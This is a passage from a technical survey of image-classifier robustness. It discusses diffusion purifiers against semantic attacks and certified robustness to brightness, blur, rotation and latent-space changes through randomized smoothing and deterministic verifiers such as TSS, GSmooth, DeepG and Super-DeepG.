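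*NADD* (2026), a newer purifier, tests its method with PGD, averaging over 20 random runs. It says the most precise way to approximate the gradient is to run the noise removal with fewer, longer steps. *ADBM* and *Keep It Real* avoided this approximation by working through the full process, so a purifier that passes *NADD*'s test, which takes less computation, may still fail theirs.

### Purifiers against warps, colours and latent attacks

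These re-evaluations tested pixel noise. The main result for a semantic attack is still from Nie and colleagues in 2022. Under the warps of stAdv, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on L-infinity noise and 53.9% for one trained on stAdv itself. Matching a specialist without having seen the attack is impressive, but the L-infinity figure from the same paper fell by 25 points under a stronger test, and the stAdv figure needs an equally strong test. There seems to be no comparable test from 2025 or 2026 of diffusion purifiers against rotations, recolouring or latent attacks.

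Larger changes need more noise to hide them. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the best $t^*$ was 0.075 for L-infinity attacks and 0.15 for stAdv. Their bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original includes the full size of the attacker's change, so the bound is weak when that change is large.

Nie and colleagues say that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. One possible reason is that noise averages out across an image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 can hide a change to a single pixel, but its average over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The overall colour therefore survives almost unchanged, and the model rebuilds the image in the attacker's colours.

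The effect on latent attacks is harder to predict. DiffPure moves a generated image to a random neighbour, whereas an exact projection would return it unchanged. This should help if the attacker has found a small, isolated region of errors. It helps less if the classifier also misclassifies most of the neighbours, and an attacker who averages over the randomness will look for such regions. Near a true class boundary, the random move may even change what the image shows.

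## Certified robustness to image transformations

Defense-GAN and DiffPure appeared robust until researchers developed stronger attacks. A certificate removes that risk for a stated range of image changes by proving that none of them alters the classifier's prediction. The best-known certificates cover small additive perturbations and hardly extend to rotations or brightness changes.

### Why a pixel certificate is too small

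Adding $b$ to all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture changes it by about $388b$ in L2 distance. A certificate for L2 changes of up to 1.5, which is large for pictures of this size, therefore covers a brightness shift of only about 0.004, or one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Rotating the picture by a few degrees usually exceeds this limit too, because it moves every edge.

A brightness change has only one parameter, so a proof needs to cover an interval of numbers instead of a region with 150,528 dimensions. The proof is trivial for whole-pixel shifts because the classifier can be run on every possible image. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, for example, produce only 49 images. The tool VeriVis works this way. Angles and brightness levels vary continuously, so a proof must also cover the values between those tested.

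### Voting over randomly transformed copies

Randomized smoothing provides such an argument. It replaces the classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which applies random settings $\varepsilon$ of a transformation $T$ to the image and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \; P_\varepsilon\big[f(T(x;\varepsilon)) = y\big].$$

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived the standard certificate for noise added to pixels in 2019. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to the parameters of many transformations.

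For brightness, $\varepsilon$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $g$ adds it to every pixel. If an attacker has already added $\alpha$, the total shift is $\alpha + \varepsilon$, so the attack only moves the mean from 0 to $\alpha$. Suppose that, before the attack, $f$ gives label A to a share $p_A$ of the randomly shifted copies and gives no other label to more than a share $p_B$. The attack does most harm if the shifts that produce A all lie at one end of the distribution, the shifts that produce the second most common label all lie at the other, and the attacker moves the mean towards that second end.

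Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. In this worst case, A's share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \alpha/\sigma)$ and the runner-up's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \alpha/\sigma)$. A keeps its lead as long as

$$\alpha < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.2, $p_A$ at 0.9 and $p_B$ at 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.256. At a shift of 0.1, A still has at least 78% of the votes. At 0.256 the guarantee ends, because both labels could have 50%. The radius is 65 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, while the pixel certificate's is one step.

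Nobody can run $f$ on every possible copy, so $p_A$ and $p_B$ must be estimated from a sample. *Position* (2025) gives the practical version of the formula, which replaces $p_A$ with a lower confidence bound and $p_B$ with an upper one. For transformations like brightness, Li and colleagues draw 100,000 copies of each image and accept a 0.1% chance of error. If 90,000 of the copies get label A, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks only from 0.256 to 0.253. With 90 copies out of 100, the bound would be about 0.775 and the radius 0.15.

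The certificate applies to $g$, not $f$, and proves only that the label stays the same. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of images whose label is both certified and correct.

### Transformations that combine into one

The derivation relied on the fact that two brightness shifts in a row are the same as one larger shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always amounts to applying it once with some other setting. Gaussian blur is resolvable, because the squared widths of two successive blurs add up. Brightness and contrast are also resolvable together. If the transformation adds $b$ and then multiplies by $e^k$, applying it twice gives

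$$e^{k'}\big(e^{k}(x + b) + b'\big) = e^{k+k'}\big(x + b + e^{-k}b'\big).$$

The contrast settings add up, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness change, and the certificate has to allow for this.

Clipping breaks the rule that successive brightness changes add up. Adding 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.9 gives 1 after clipping to the maximum, and subtracting 0.2 then gives 0.8 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping, so their proof doesn't strictly cover an image that a camera or file format has clipped.

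They also treat whole-pixel shifts as resolvable when a mirror image of the picture fills the empty edge. But shifting a row of three pixels, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), one place to the right gives (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), and shifting it back gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) rather than the original, because the 0.3 has left the frame. The rule does hold for shifts that wrap around. Their translation result, 50.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels, is therefore doubtful for the mirror-filled shifts that the paper describes.

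### Covering the gaps between sampled angles

Rotation is not resolvable, because rotated pixels land between grid points and their values must be averaged from neighbouring pixels. Two rotations of 15 degrees therefore give a slightly different image from one rotation of 30. As a result, voting over random rotations of an already rotated image differs from voting over rotations of the original, and the certification formula for resolvable transformations does not apply.

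Li and colleagues return to pixel noise for this case. A pixel certificate is too small to cover a whole rotation, but it can cover the difference between two nearly equal angles. They rotate the image to many sampled angles $\alpha_i$, add random pixel noise to each rotated image, and compute an L2 radius for each from the votes. If every sampled angle gets the same label, and $R$ is the smallest of these radii, the proof covers the whole range as long as

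$$\max_\alpha \min_i \big\| T(x;\alpha) - T(x;\alpha_i) \big\|_2 < R.$$

In other words, every possible rotation of the image must be within $R$ of a sampled one.

The left side still involves infinitely many angles, so Li and colleagues measure the distance at a second, finer set of angles and add a margin to cover the angles in between. The margin depends on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared distance can change as the angle changes. They calculate the constant from the contrast between neighbouring pixels and from each pixel's distance to the centre, since pixels near the edge move furthest.

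Splitting the work this way saves a lot of time because the finer set never goes through the classifier. In one CIFAR-10 setting, with 556 sampled angles and about 200 finer ones between each adjacent pair, the distance calculation took less than two seconds per image. The classifier then processes up to 10,000 noisy copies at each of the 556 angles. The program moves to the next angle as soon as the radius is clearly large enough, and stops at the first angle that fails.

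The sampled angles have to be very close together. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, $R$ is 1.16, which for an ImageNet image is a root-mean-square change of about 0.8/255.

The method blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame. This removes the effect of how the corners are filled, which mattered in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, but it also discards about a fifth of the image.

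An attacker might also rotate the image with slightly different software. To allow for this, Li and colleagues certify some combinations of transformations that include an extra L2 change of up to 0.05. This is very small, since just rounding an ImageNet picture to 256 levels per channel changes it by about 0.4. A particular certificate may tolerate a larger change, but the stated guarantee doesn't cover it.

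### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 ImageNet images. The last two columns show the accuracy of the smoothed classifier and of an undefended network under the stronger of two adaptive attacks. The undefended network has 74.4% accuracy on unaltered images.

| Change | Range | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
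| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | Squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotation | ±30 degrees | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30 degrees, ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |

The certificate is most valuable for brightness. Li and colleagues write that random brightness changes within 40% cut the undefended network's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%, although their results table gives 19.6% for what appears to be the same test. By either figure, the smoothed classifier is certified on more than three times as many images as the undefended network classifies correctly under these changes.

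The pixel noise used to prove robustness to rotation and scaling reduces accuracy on unaltered images to 46.2% and 50.8%, respectively, and under the scaling attack the undefended network does better than the smoothed one. For rotation, halving the noise level $\sigma$ to 0.25 raises accuracy on unaltered images to 55.6% but reduces certified accuracy to 9.8%, while doubling it to 1 reduces both, to 32.2% and 20.0%. The network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten rotations kept 56% accuracy under a grid search over rotations and shifts, but without any proof of robustness.

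On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 87.0% for brightness within 40%, 70.6% for rotations within 10 degrees and 63.6% for rotations within 30 degrees.

A classifier certified against some transformations may gain little robustness to others. Li and colleagues certified a classifier against combined blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, then tested it on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Its accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the undefended network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that offers no certificate.

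### Transformations without a formula

TSS needs a separate analysis for each transformation. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, try to avoid this by training a surrogate network to imitate the transformation, which allows them to treat changes such as zoom blur and pixelation. The surrogate has the form

$$T(x;\theta) \approx H\big(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)\big),$$

where $F_1$ encodes the setting, $F_2$ encodes the image, and $H$ turns the sum into the altered picture. Because the setting enters by addition, part of the transformation behaves like a brightness shift. A second source of noise, which they add inside the surrogate, takes care of the rest.

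In the version they use, $F_1$ is linear, with matrix $A_1$. The certified radius is

$$R = \frac{1}{2M}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big), \qquad M = \max_\xi \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{r(\xi)^2}{\sigma_2^2}},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the noise on the setting, $\sigma_2$ is the noise inside the surrogate, and $\xi$ is the attacker's setting. The number $r(\xi)$ measures how far the transformation is from behaving additively there. If $r$ is zero everywhere, $M$ is $1/\sigma_1$ and the formula is the same as for brightness. With $\sigma_1$ at 0.2, $\sigma_2$ at 0.1 and $r$ at 0.5, the radius in the earlier example would shrink from 0.256 to 0.181.

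Hao and colleagues report that GSmooth achieves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 44.6% for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. None of the methods they compared it with could certify any of these transformations. For rotations within 10 degrees, GSmooth's certified accuracy is 65.6%, five points below that of TSS, which has a bound made specifically for rotation.

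The proof depends on the surrogate's error and on $M$, both of which are hard to bound. Hao and colleagues show that if the error is at most $\epsilon$, the radius shrinks by at most a factor of $1 - A\epsilon$, where $A$ depends on the surrogate. But this requires a bound on the error for every image and setting in the range, which measurements on test images cannot provide. They find $M$ by numerical search, and if the search misses the true maximum, $M$ is too small and the certified radius is too large. Unless someone bounds both quantities rigorously, the results are better described as strong evidence than as proof.

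### Certificates without random sampling

Deterministic verifiers prove a property of the original network without voting, and their proofs are not subject to sampling error. One such verifier, Semantify-NN, which Mohapatra and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds the transformation to the network as extra layers whose inputs are the angle or colour shift. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) explains that tools for norm-bounded changes can then check the enlarged network. The resulting bounds are loose because the method approximates each sine, cosine and maximum separately and the errors accumulate.

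DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the whole transformation as one function. As the angle varies over a small interval, each pixel's value traces a curve, and DeepG encloses that curve between two straight lines. For the lower line, it finds the best line below the curve at a set of sampled angles, then lowers it by a margin, again computed from a Lipschitz constant, so that it stays below the curve at every angle. For example, if the gap between curve and line can change by at most 0.4 per degree, and no angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a sampled one, a margin of 0.02 is enough.

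A verifier then carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. It certifies the interval if the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Certifying a range of 60 degrees requires a separate proof for each small interval.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's slow step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST rotations within 30 degrees, both methods certified 98 of 100 digits, every one that the network classified correctly. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 10 degrees, both certified 65% of images, while the network classified 74% correctly. DeepG took 2,390 seconds and Super-DeepG took 1.9.

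Li and colleagues list DeepG at no more than 85.8% for MNIST rotations within 30 degrees, against 97.4% for TSS, a smoothing method, over a wider range. Cohen and colleagues got 86% from DeepG with 6-degree intervals and 98% with 1-degree intervals, so coarse intervals probably account for much of the reported gap.

| Method | What the certificate covers | Confidence | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
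| TSS | Smoothed classifier, all settings in the range | 99.9% | Usually under 100 s (MNIST), under 200 s (CIFAR-10), 200 to 2,000 s (ImageNet) |
| GSmooth | Smoothed classifier, if the surrogate is accurate and the search finds the maximum | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepG | Original network, all settings in the range | No sampling error | 211 s (MNIST), 2,390 s (CIFAR-10) |
| Super-DeepG | Original network, all settings in the range | No sampling error | 0.40 s (MNIST), 1.9 s (CIFAR-10) |

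The times come from different hardware and different ranges of angles, so only the large differences are meaningful. The smoothed classifiers must also process many copies of an image to label it, and the table leaves out this extra computation.

Size is still the main limit on deterministic methods. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), most formal verification works only on models much smaller than those in practical use, while smoothing can treat a large network as a black box. Super-DeepG's largest test was on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. For rotations within 5 degrees, it certified 18% of images in 3.7 seconds each, using a network with no special training for rotation.

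Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify systems that detect runways during landing. The camera's viewpoint changes as the aircraft approaches, and rotating or shifting the image doesn't capture that change. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends formal verification from those simpler transformations to homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves.

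### Certificates over a generator's latent space

Smoothing is straightforward in a latent space, because adding two changes to a code one after the other is the same as adding their sum. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add noise to the codes of StyleGAN and BigGAN and apply the same radius formula as for brightness. They also use a generator with 15 or 18 named visual concepts, switch each concept at random, and prove how many concepts can be switched without changing the classifier's label.

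Other methods certify narrower regions. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) covers the straight line between two codes and can also bound the probability of a correct answer along it. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses meaningful directions already present in trained GANs. For face recognition, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) certifies an ellipsoid, which allows larger changes along some directions than others.

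All of these proofs apply to the classifier and the generator together, and a photograph is seldom exactly in the generator's range. A pixel certificate could cover the difference between a photograph and its reconstruction, but that difference is usually too large. The Stable Diffusion autoencoder that Shaar and colleagues tested had a root-mean-square error of about 13/255. For an image with 150,528 values, this is an L2 distance of nearly 20, while the pixel radius in the rotation example was 1.16. Zhang and colleagues test only generated images and state that they do not claim universal guarantees.

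A latent radius, like a latent budget, depends on the scale of the generator's codes, so its size means little by itself. The true label may also change inside the certified region, as it did for some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) shows that nearby BigGAN codes can produce images with sharply different content, so it certifies robustness only along single directions in which the content changes continuously. Zhang and colleagues cannot detect changes in the true label because they use the prediction on which their two classifiers agree as the reference label, rather than a human judgement.

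*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a separate generator for each class and states that this approach assumes the generators produce perturbations of realistic images. Its evidence for this assumption is a random walk through the latent space in which successive images mostly looked alike.
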